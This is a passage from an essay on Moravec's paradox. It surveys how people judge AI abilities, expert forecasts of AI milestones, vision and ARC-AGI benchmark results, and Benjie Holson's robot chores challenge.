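Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) investigated whether people do carry a judgement that far in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, using a much wider range of questions. The questions came from 79 tests covering school subjects, law, business and puzzles designed to be hard for language models. A participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such judgements.

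In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people didn't revise their estimate. They didn't think a model's answer to a physics question showed whether it knew Japanese literature. Vafa and colleagues had to train a small language model to find pairs that would change people's minds. The model succeeded, which shows that the changes followed a pattern.

This is evidence against the idea that people rate machines on a single scale of intelligence and revise the rating after every answer. Dreyfuss and Raux think that people apply the Ability Model separately to each group of related skills. People might then infer a lot about a machine's ability at easy algebra from its performance on hard algebra, but very little about its ability to write poetry. If so, Mitchell's worry that a win at Go makes a machine look generally intelligent applies more to famous victories, which come with months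 of publicity, than to single quiz answers, though the experiments did not test famous victories.

Vafa and colleagues also used the judgements to model which questions people would give to different systems. When mistakes mattered little, larger models did better on the questions people would give them. But when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because a few good answers made people overconfident in them.

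A more capable model can be worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user has 100 questions of each of the three types. He soon sees that the first model is limited and gives it only arithmetic, so it gets all 100 right. He sees the second solve multivariable calculus and trusts it with everything, so it gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, he is better off with the weaker model.

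People also start with different expectations of AI and of one another. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 online workers answer sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. Those who received no feedback put other people's scores an average of 0.8 questions above their own, and the AI's 3.0 questions above.

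The remaining participants saw the true scores after every set. They adjusted their ratings quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. The researchers had chosen AI systems about as accurate as the human partners in each subject, yet after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

The participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less from subject to subject than a person's. A person can be good at mathematics and hopeless at art history, but the participants apparently thought of an AI as about equally good at everything, which is the opposite of a jagged profile. This expectation is compatible with what Vafa and colleagues found, since someone can expect a machine to be good at all subjects and still not change their estimate of its poetry after seeing its algebra.

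Participants may have given high ratings because they expected AI to work like the older machines they knew, rather than because of human-difficulty projection. ChatGPT was only weeks old, and many of them probably thought of a computer as something that looks facts up.

### Using a tool without knowing where it fails

Gans uses a bridge of uneven spans to illustrate why users meet a machine's weak spots more often than its average performance would lead them to expect. Gans also works out when a person should use such a machine at all. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers at randomly scattered points and interpolates between them. If two neighboring points are a distance X apart, the expected squared error between them is zero at either end, X/4 in the middle and X/6 on average.

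Using the AI is worth 1 minus the error divided by q, where q is large if mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Not using it is worth zero. Suppose the gaps average three units. Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones, so if the points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task averages six units. The average error a user experiences is therefore 6/6, or 1.

A lawyer for whom mistakes are fairly serious, with q at 0.8, loses 0.25 per task on average if she can't see where the gaps are and uses the AI for everything. A benchmark that gave each gap equal weight would show an average error of 0.5, which would lead her to expect a gain of 0.375. She needs a map of the gaps, which would make her what Gans calls a calibrated user. She would then use the AI only where its error is below 0.8, so she would gain on every task she gave it.

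Someone who judges a machine by what people find hard may be wrong about where it fails. If the machine's weak spots are unrelated to human difficulty, this user chooses tasks for it no better than someone choosing at random, but with more confidence. Gans shows that even a sophisticated user is slow to learn where the machine fails when tasks differ in many ways. He derives his results from assumptions rather than from observing users, so they show what could happen in an office but not how often it does.

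Overrating and underrating AI may also differ in how much harm they do. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who decide how much effort to put into each project they do with an AI. Those who overrate the AI put in too little. A more capable AI can then reduce the total amount of successful work, because they cut their effort by more than the improvement justifies. Those who underrate it put in too much, so they still benefit from a better AI, but more slowly. An employer who pays for the AI may even profit from their caution.

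This asymmetry depends on whether people who underrate an AI still use it. The cautious workers in the model do, whereas participants in the delegation experiment would have lost most by refusing it altogether. Overrating is therefore worse where people use a tool without checking it enough, but underrating can be worse where it stops them from using the tool at all.

People can also misjudge a machine that they use every day. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment in which METR had experienced programmers work on their own projects, doing some real tasks with AI tools and others without. The programmers expected the tools to make them more than 20 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed they had saved time, but they took 19 per cent longer with the tools. The slowdown may no longer hold, since the tools date from early 2025, but inexperience with the work is unlikely to explain the misjudgement.

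### What AI researchers forecast in 2016

Machine-learning experts know much more than the public about how these systems work, so we might expect them to rely less on what people find hard when they judge machines. Their forecasts provide a rough check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues worked with the research group AI Impacts in May and June 2016 to survey 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked when machines would reach 32 milestones, and between 24 and about 50 researchers considered each one.

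The table gives the date by which the respondents, taken together, thought a milestone had a 50 per cent chance of being feasible:

| Milestone and the survey's definition | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | early 2022 | Not reached by then |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | early 2026 | Reached by about 2023 |
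| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | Reached by about the end of 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, including choosing the theorems | about 2060 | Partly reached by October 2026 |

The laundry forecast was too early. In 2022, Yahav Avigal and colleagues presented SpeedFolding, a two-armed robot that folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, when earlier systems had managed three to six. At a minute and a half or more per garment, it was still very slow for a shop. Robots have since folded many kinds of clothes, but a video of a neatly folded shirt doesn't meet the forecast's definition unless someone also times the robot against shop staff.

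Essays came about three years early. GPT-4, released in March 2023, got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays. Whether such essays meet the second half of the definition depends on what counts as a plagiarism detector. Ordinary detectors look for text copied from existing documents, so newly written text usually passes. The definition doesn't mention software that tries to recognise AI writing, which is a different product.

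The Putnam is an annual competition for university students in the United States and Canada, with twelve problems worth 120 points in total. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 on the 2024 exam, which had been public for almost a year. The best student had scored 90. A month later, the start-up Axiom reported that its system had solved all twelve problems on the new exam with proofs in Lean, although some took it longer than the six hours students get. By either result, the milestone came more than twenty years earlier than forecast.

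Research mathematics is harder to score. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture and its hundreds of manuscripts are strong evidence that machines can prove publishable theorems. But people had posed those problems, and the definition requires machines to routinely generate the theorems as well as prove them. Even if machines do not meet the full definition until 2035, the forecast will have been about 25 years too late.

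### How later forecasts did

A forecast that gives an event a 50 per cent chance by some date isn't necessarily bad if the event happens a few years earlier or later. Probabilities for a fixed period are easier to judge. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 follow-up survey in which small groups of researchers gave the chance of reaching some of the same milestones within ten years. For folding laundry, the median answer of 16 researchers was 55 per cent. For doing well in the Putnam, the median of 27 was 5 per cent, and three quarters gave 10 per cent or less.

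The Putnam result came about six years into the ten-year period. Events with a 5 per cent chance sometimes happen, so this alone doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated. In 2016 researchers gave robots an even chance of reaching the laundry milestone within six years, but in 2019 they gave them about the same chance of reaching it within the next ten.

Other groups made similar mistakes about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, to estimate the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The average estimate was 8.6 per cent among experts and 2.3 per cent among superforecasters. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

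AI researchers have moved their forecasts earlier. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, more than 2,700 of them gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year before had put the date at 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that the median expert on its panel is probably still underestimating progress substantially. It based this conclusion on recent benchmark results, which mostly measure work that a computer can check. The experts could be too cautious about such work and still be right about jobs that involve a lot of other work.

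Experts have also been too optimistic about laundry and other tasks. Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast and the promised fleets of self-driving cars are well-known cases. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still needed radiologists, partly because the job involves much more than recognising patterns in a scan. Grace and colleagues' respondents expected machines to match the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II by 2022. DeepMind's AlphaStar had overtaken 99.8 per cent of ranked players by 2019, but had not reached the level of the very best when the company moved on to other work.

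### Does projection explain the experts' errors?

If experts projected human difficulty onto machines, their forecasts would be too early for tasks people find easy and too late for tasks people find hard. The forecasts for laundry and the Putnam math competition fit this pattern very well. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, and the median Putnam score is often 0 or 1 out of 120. Forecasts for self-driving cars fit too, since most adults learn to drive.

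But some forecasts don't fit this pattern. Reading medical scans takes people years of training, yet Hinton expected machines to master it sooner than they did. The forecast for StarCraft at the highest level was also too early. The survey's respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by early 2020, and the program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in July 2019. They evidently didn't assume that a game is hard for machines because only champions play it well. People easily understand speech in a noisy room, yet the forecast that machines would do so by 2024 was, if anything, slightly late, since OpenAI released its capable speech recogniser Whisper in 2022.

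Another explanation is that experts extrapolated from the technology they knew. In 2016 neural networks were improving rapidly at games and images, but nobody had a promising way to make them prove theorems. A researcher could therefore have predicted that AI was decades from doing well on the Putnam math competition without considering how hard students find it. Language models then learned to write essays, program and do mathematics, while robots improved more slowly. On this account, experts were too pessimistic about computer work and too optimistic about manual work for reasons unrelated to how hard people find either.

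Comparing tasks within each group could help separate the explanations. Among the computer tasks, the essay milestone took about 70 per cent of the time forecast and the Putnam under 30 per cent, so the forecast was further off, even in proportion to its length, for the task that people find harder. Among the physical tasks, respondents expected a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a five-kilometre race through city streets in 2028, six years after they expected robots to fold laundry. A humanoid robot has since won a half-marathon in Beijing. If robots outrun the best athletes before they fold clothes as fast as a shop assistant, that will also support projection as the explanation, because both tasks need a body.

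Even this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the distant forecasts can't yet be fully scored. In 2026, a forecast for 2050 can be proved wrong if machines have already mastered the task, but nobody can yet show that the date was too early. The respondents gave distant dates mostly to tasks that people find hard, so the errors visible so far would tend to look like projection even if the respondents had erred equally often in both directions. A fair count would have to wait until around the middle of the century, when they expected machines to write novels, perform surgery and manage other feats on their list.

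The forecasts may also be too unstable to reveal any one bias. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 50 per cent date was 45 years away. They asked other researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same question, and the 50 per cent date was 122 years away. If a change of wording can move a forecast by 77 years, a gap of 24 years between forecast and event does not need a special explanation.

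Dreyfuss and Raux have direct evidence of projection among the public, because they varied human difficulty and measured how predictions changed. Nobody has done this with experts. The expert surveys recorded dates and probabilities but not the reasons for them, so projection is consistent with many of the errors but hasn't been shown to cause them. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of experts the same technical description of an unfamiliar task and telling only one group that most people fail it. If that group gave later dates, human difficulty would be influencing their forecasts.

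## Where the paradox has weakened in seeing and everyday reasoning

Recognising objects in photographs, which small children do without effort, used to be a standard example of Moravec's paradox. In 2011, forty-five years after MIT's Summer Vision Project, the winner of the field's main contest still misnamed about a quarter of the photographs, even with five guesses at each. Machines had recently become good at the task when Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2016.

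The contest took its photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that online workers had labelled. Programs trained on about 1.2 million of them and then had to name the object in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. The winner's error rate was 25.8 per cent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, one with many layers, and got 15.3 per cent wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best team. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6 per cent.

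### How machines learned to recognise objects

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. The first layer moves small filters across this grid. If a filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1, three neighbouring points with brightness 10, 10 and 200 give −10 + 0 + 200 = 190, while three points with brightness 100 give 0. A large result therefore marks an edge. Later layers combine these results into textures, then into parts such as wheels or ears, and finally into a score for each category.

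These weights start as random numbers, and a training program adjusts them without anyone choosing their values. The program compares the network's answers with the labels, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and changes each weight slightly.

A filter repeats the same small calculation at thousands of places in the picture, and each calculation is independent of the others. Graphics processors suit this work because engineers designed them to calculate many pixels at once. The Toronto network trained for five or six days on two gaming cards, which performed roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. At 1 MIPS, Moravec's figure for the computer running a typical AI program before 1990, the same training would have taken about 16,000 years. But the cards would have been little use without labelled photographs, and ImageNet appeared only in 2009, so the date of the breakthrough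 fits the missing-data explanation as well as it fits Moravec's.

Some newspapers announced in 2015 that machines could see better than people. They were comparing error rates on a test that involved sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. The human error rate came mainly from Andrej Karpathy, who practised on the test and then got 5.1 per cent of 1,500 photographs wrong. About 120 of the categories are breeds of dog, and few people can tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier, so the machines did better partly because the test included distinctions that people find hard.

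Image models now do much more than name objects. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 92.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on college-level questions that come with images. *DAYJOB*, a set of tests from Surge AI, which sells training data, includes specialist charts such as contour maps and the survival curves doctors use. Gemini 4 Argon has the top score on these charts, 71.6 per cent.

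### Tests of basic vision

In January 2026, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* treated vision as a former example of the paradox. That same month, Chen and colleagues presented vision as close to a current example. They based 388 questions on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. The tasks included following a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow and counting the blocks in a stack. In a pilot study, Gemini 3 Pro was about 20 per cent behind six-year-olds.

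In November, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) published *HumanSightBench*, a larger test of newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. They kept only questions that three people had all answered correctly, then removed those that models already handled well.

Reading clocks is the best-known weakness. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports the first results of the ClockBench test, in which people's median error was three minutes and the best model's was an hour. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top model read about half the clocks correctly by April 2026.

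| Task | People | Best model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks (ClockBench) | 89.1% | 13.3% | 2025 |
| Reading clocks (ClockBench) | about 90% | about 50% | April 2026 |
| Children's visual tasks (Chen and colleagues) | 94.1% | 49.7% | January 2026 |
| Counting stacked blocks (Chen and colleagues) | 100% | 20.5% | January 2026 |
| Tracing lines (Su and colleagues) | all three people | 84% within three tries | November 2026 |
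| Counting (Su and colleagues) | all three people | 27.5% within three tries | November 2026 |

The clock gap has narrowed from 76 points to about 40. On a separate set of clocks, *State Beyond Appearance* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22 per cent at the strictest tolerance and 41 per cent at a looser one. Reading clocks is also an odd example of an effortless skill. Children spend a good deal of time learning it at school, and ClockBench includes mirrored dials and Roman numerals. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must also notice when the hands show an impossible time. Adults got about one clock in ten wrong.

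Line tracing has probably also improved. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, Gemini 3 Pro followed 83.3 per cent of the lines correctly and most other models followed none, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. But in a similar task, connecting lines, Gemini scored 13.2 per cent, GPT-5.2 31.6 per cent and adults 89.5 per cent. Astra's 84 per cent in November was on a different set of questions, and the eight models' scores are all multiples of 4 per cent, which suggests that the set had only 25 questions.

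Counting is the most persistent of these weaknesses. Belotti and colleagues had already found that models were poor at counting zeros in a table. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, from an earlier round of testing, the task is to count the rings that have exactly the same colour as a marked one. There are 106, and Astra answered 56, 78 and 121 on its three tries. The task is easy for people in the sense that hardly anyone who takes enough care will fail, but it is tedious because it takes time.

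Su and colleagues removed the questions that models could already answer, which lowers the scores. If seven in ten candidate questions were removed, Astra's overall score of 65.6 per cent on the rest would correspond to about 90 per cent on all of them. They also gave a model credit if any of its three tries was right, which raises the scores. A model with an independent 30 per cent chance on each try would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, of the questions. Real tries tend to repeat the same mistake, so Astra's chance on each try is probably higher than 30 per cent, but its score doesn't mean that a user can trust two answers in three.

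Some failures may also come from how a model has to answer. People often solve a maze by drawing on it, whereas a chatbot has to describe the route in words. Chen and colleagues therefore let image generators draw their answers and saw promising gains in tracking lines and spotting small differences, but the results were still unreliable.

A weakness in one model isn't necessarily shared by others. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four systems on the same eye charts, asking which way each symbol pointed, a task opticians give to small children. In their fast modes, GPT got 97 per cent right and Gemini 43 per cent. With time to reason, Grok improved from 64 to 97 per cent, while GPT got slightly worse.

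The comparisons with children are the weakest part of this evidence because some involve very few children. *KidVis* (2026), another such test, took its human baseline of about 95 points from three children aged six to seven.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The tests therefore deliberately look for cases that fit Moravec's paradox. They can show how long a gap lasts once researchers have found it, but not how common such gaps are.

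In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background, and some form closed loops. In the second grid, the space inside each loop is yellow. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, gives an average human time of about 30 seconds per puzzle.

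ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but often combines several rules. In one puzzle, a key in the grid matches colours to numbers of holes, and the solver must recolour other shapes by how many holes they have. These puzzles take people about 300 seconds and are not especially easy for them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports that panels of people solved every puzzle but that the average person scored 60 per cent.

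ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. In one, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols, and has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning.

| Version | Released | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | below 20% for most approaches until 2024 | 97.5% (July 2026) |
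| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (May 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The July scores in the table are from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The first version stayed hard for AI systems for about five years, the second for little more than a year, and the third for a few months.

Both September scores belong to GPT-6 Astra. They differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving it with a list of moves and some brief notes. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

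OpenAI's settings let the model keep its reasoning and replace old parts of the record with a summary. They raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison for Astra on non-public games. Astra scored lower with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, than with the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own memory features. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with reasoning effort set to none.

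The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, but Sol had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7. For comparing a machine with people, the adapter seems fairer, since the human players could remember what they had been thinking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that are available to all customers and were not developed for the test. ARC Prize nevertheless believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

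A claim made after Astra's release suggests that memory was holding back other models too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed all the levels with Strands Agents' toolkit for AI agents, compared with an official ARC Prize score of 30.16 per cent. The official score is the one to use until somebody other than the toolkit's makers repeats the result.

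People can solve every ARC-AGI-3 game, but a player's score depends on how many actions they take compared with the median for people who completed each level. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. At least in these games, machines no longer need far more trial and error than people.

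### Common-sense questions

Moravec included common sense among the things that are hard to automate, and researchers later tested it with short questions. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one such test, the Winograd schema challenge, in 2011. In a typical item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too large, and the solver must say what is too large. If "large" is changed to "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the solver seems to need to know how objects fit into containers.

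The best program in the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to, got 58 per cent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar questions got about 90 per cent. HellaSwag, a test from that year, asks which of four endings makes sense after a description of an everyday scene. People scored about 96 per cent, and the best model at the time scored under 50. GPT-4 scored 95 per cent in 2023.

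But the early successes on Winograd questions were partly an effect of the scoring. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave credit only if a model answered both versions of a question correctly, which a guesser manages a quarter of the time instead of half. Popular language models without the extra training then did about as well as chance. The 2019 scores were therefore poor evidence of common sense. The result doesn't show that current models lack it, because the models tested were much weaker than GPT-4.

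Even a perfect score would leave out part of what people mean by the term. The trophy question mentions the two objects that matter and asks about their size. Someone packing for a move has to notice unprompted that the trophy won't fit, which is closer to the open-ended reasoning that Narayanan considers unsolved.

### Skill or preparation for the test

A company can raise a model's score by training it on similar questions, and old tests also end up in training data because people discuss them online. There is good evidence that this happened with ARC-AGI. OpenAI trained the version of o3 that did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 on most of the public practice puzzles. A year later, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning referred to digits by the colours ARC uses for them, even though the model had received the puzzles as grids of digits with no mention of ARC or colours.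 It could hardly have done so without having seen many such puzzles.

This doesn't mean the model had memorised the answers, since ARC Prize keeps some puzzles back for testing. But knowing the format still gives a model an advantage, which may disappear when the format changes. In March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the first two versions as effectively saturated, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent on the third. The harness's memory limits caused part of that drop, so not all of it is evidence of narrow training.

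A score on an object recognition test can be inflated and still reflect real progress. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues followed ImageNet's original procedure to collect new test photographs. The networks' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones. The same year, Andrei Barbu and colleagues made a harder test by photographing household objects from odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair lying on its side, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 points. Later networks made up most of this loss after training on far more pictures.

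The best evidence that machines have acquired a skill comes from ARC-AGI-3, because a model can't look up the rules of a game that nobody has published. In a separate trial where it could run code, Astra wrote a program to navigate the maze game, then added rules for fighting and for predicting where the patrols would go. OpenAI also points out that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended.

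A sceptic can reply that a company could train a model on thousands of invented games that resemble ARC's, and that Slay the Spire 2 resembles the first Slay the Spire. But if the practice games are varied enough, training for the test largely amounts to teaching the skill, and the important question is how far that skill extends. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

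The skill also doesn't extend to seeing. ARC-AGI-3 sends the model each screen as text, so Astra could beat most people at the games without looking at a picture. In their earlier round of testing, Su and colleagues gave it a picture of a speech bubble containing the nonsense word "cirto". Astra read it as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", all three times.

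## Where the paradox has weakened in physical work, and where it holds

Seeing an object is only the first step in handling it. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot makers to have their robots do fifteen everyday tasks that he had filmed himself doing. He had been disappointed by a robot competition in Beijing that included kickboxing, because he thought people mainly wanted robots to do their chores. By December, Physical Intelligence's robots could do most of the tasks, but on average they succeeded only about half the time.

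### Fifteen chores

Holson saw most progress coming from robots that learn by demonstration. An operator steers a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to copy the recorded movements. He listed four weaknesses of this method. Operators couldn't feel the forces on the robot's wrists and could do little with its fingers except open and close them. The robots had no useful sense of touch, and their movements were accurate only to within one to three centimetres. These weaknesses matter little when folding a towel, so Holson picked tasks where he expected them to matter more.

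An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working without an operator. The robot could take ten times as long as Holson had. The table shows who had completed each task by the time he announced a second round:

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (unclaimed) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
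| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (unclaimed) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Use a key (Physical Intelligence, with two grippers) |
| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog-waste bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without tools (unclaimed) |
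| Wet work | Wipe a counter (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own hand (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

How surprising this was depends on what Holson had expected, and accounts of that differ. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that he expected the tasks to take years. But in the interview, he recalls aiming for some bronze medals within a month or two, silver and gold over the next six months, and the hardest tasks after a year or a year and a half. When Holson announced the second round in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, he called the results about a year and three months early, which agrees with the longest estimate in the interview. His original post forecast several years for only one task, the dress shirt, which he expected to take three to ten years, and nobody had claimed that medal.

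### How a robot learns a chore

Physical Intelligence used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands for a robot. Such a network usually starts as a model trained on pictures and text. Physical Intelligence builds on one from Google's Gemma family, according to *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2*. The network therefore has information about what a teapot looks like and what people do with it before it controls an arm.

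The company then pre-trains the network on recordings of robots doing a wide range of tasks. At each moment in a recording, the network predicts the robot's next movement. If an operator moved the gripper four centimetres to the left and the network predicted one, training adjusts the weights to reduce the three-centimetre error. Over many recordings, the network can learn skills that most chores share, such as lining up a gripper with a handle before closing it.

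Fine-tuning repeats this procedure with recordings of a single new task. Most of Holson's tasks required under nine hours of data, or fewer than 540 demonstrations if each takes a minute.

Physical Intelligence reports that the robots succeeded 52 per cent of the time and completed 72 per cent of a task on average. Scientific American credits the company with eleven of the fifteen tasks, but this includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a metal tool. Holson's rules forbid the tool, and the company doesn't count the task, so the fair number is ten.

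A standard vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without pre-training on robot data completed none of the tasks and got 9 per cent of the way through them on average. A few hours of demonstrations were therefore not enough by themselves, and the successful robots must have reused something from other tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the amount of robot data or its variety made the difference.

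Suppose a chore has ten stages and the robot has a 93.7 per cent chance of completing each one. It would finish 0.937¹⁰, or 52 per cent, of its attempts and get 71 per cent of the way on average, close to the reported figures. To finish 99 per cent of its attempts, it would have to complete each stage 99.9 per cent of the time, failing at each about one-sixtieth as often.

### The key, the sock and the pan

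In Holson's version of the key task, somebody drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand. The robot has to bring the right key into position without putting the ring down, then push the key into the lock and turn it. People shuffle the keys between their fingers, which a gripper with two flat jaws can't do. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used both grippers to turn it round. Holson accepted this but left a medal open for a robot that does the task with one hand.

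To turn a sock inside out, a robot has to push part of its gripper into a narrow tube of cloth, pinch the fabric from inside and pull it back through. The gripper was an awkward shape for this, and the cloth can bunch up in many ways. Still, the model learned the task from about eight hours of data.

Washing the pan involves a soft sponge, slippery surfaces and water, which most robots aren't built to withstand. It is also easy to fake. Several commenters complained that robots in the cleaning videos waved a sponge around without cleaning anything, so Holson's second round includes a ketchup spill that the robot must remove completely.

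Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots have none and rely entirely on cameras, including some mounted close to the fingers. When a robot spreads peanut butter, the camera shows the knife pressing down and the bread squashing, and the network can use this to estimate how hard the robot is pushing. Holson says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do this way.

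The experts also disagreed about which tasks were hardest. Holson gave the key a gold medal and the sandwich a silver, but Physical Intelligence thought the sandwich was harder because the robot has to scoop and spread with delicate force. Both tasks are easy for most adults, so human difficulty was little help in ranking them.

### Limits of the trial

The results come from Physical Intelligence's own report, and the company had a reason to publish good ones. A video is also very weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that succeeds half the time needs only about two takes on average to film a success. The company did publish its average success rate, which a video contest doesn't require, and it acknowledges that the robots were often inconsistent.

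The company also trained separately for each task. Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and estimates that each step towards working more generally takes about ten times as much data. Two such steps would increase nine hours of data to 900, or more than five months of full-time recording for a single chore.

The gripper made two gold medals impossible because it was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and couldn't peel an orange without a tool. A better hand might solve both problems without any progress in AI. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era claimed to have peeled an orange with robot hands alone. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the company also claimed to have beaten Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock by 25 and 30 per cent.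 These are again a company's claims about its own robot, but they suggest that the gripper was the main obstacle to peeling the orange.

Holson's second round has fifteen more tasks. Some require speed, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away or hammering in a nail. Others require strength and moving around a room, such as putting on a fitted sheet, or working with a person, such as carrying a coffee table through a door. No company appears to have published a trial of these tasks comparable to Physical Intelligence's trial of the first round.

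The new tasks also fit Moravec's paradox less well, because some of them aren't easy for people either. Holson chose them after robots had completed most of the first list. He says that separating an egg yolk is challenging for many people and that putting on a duvet cover is hard for people and robots alike. He breaks a fried egg one time in three when sliding it out of the pan. He also dropped the rule that videos must run at normal speed, because companies rarely followed it.

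### Why backflips came before a glass of water

The Beijing competition that had disappointed Holson was held again in August 2026, with more than 2,000 robots. One, Tiangong Ultra, ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, 0.94 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026). A year earlier, the fastest robot there had run at half Bolt's speed, as Open Magazine's *The Robot Olympics* (2026) notes.

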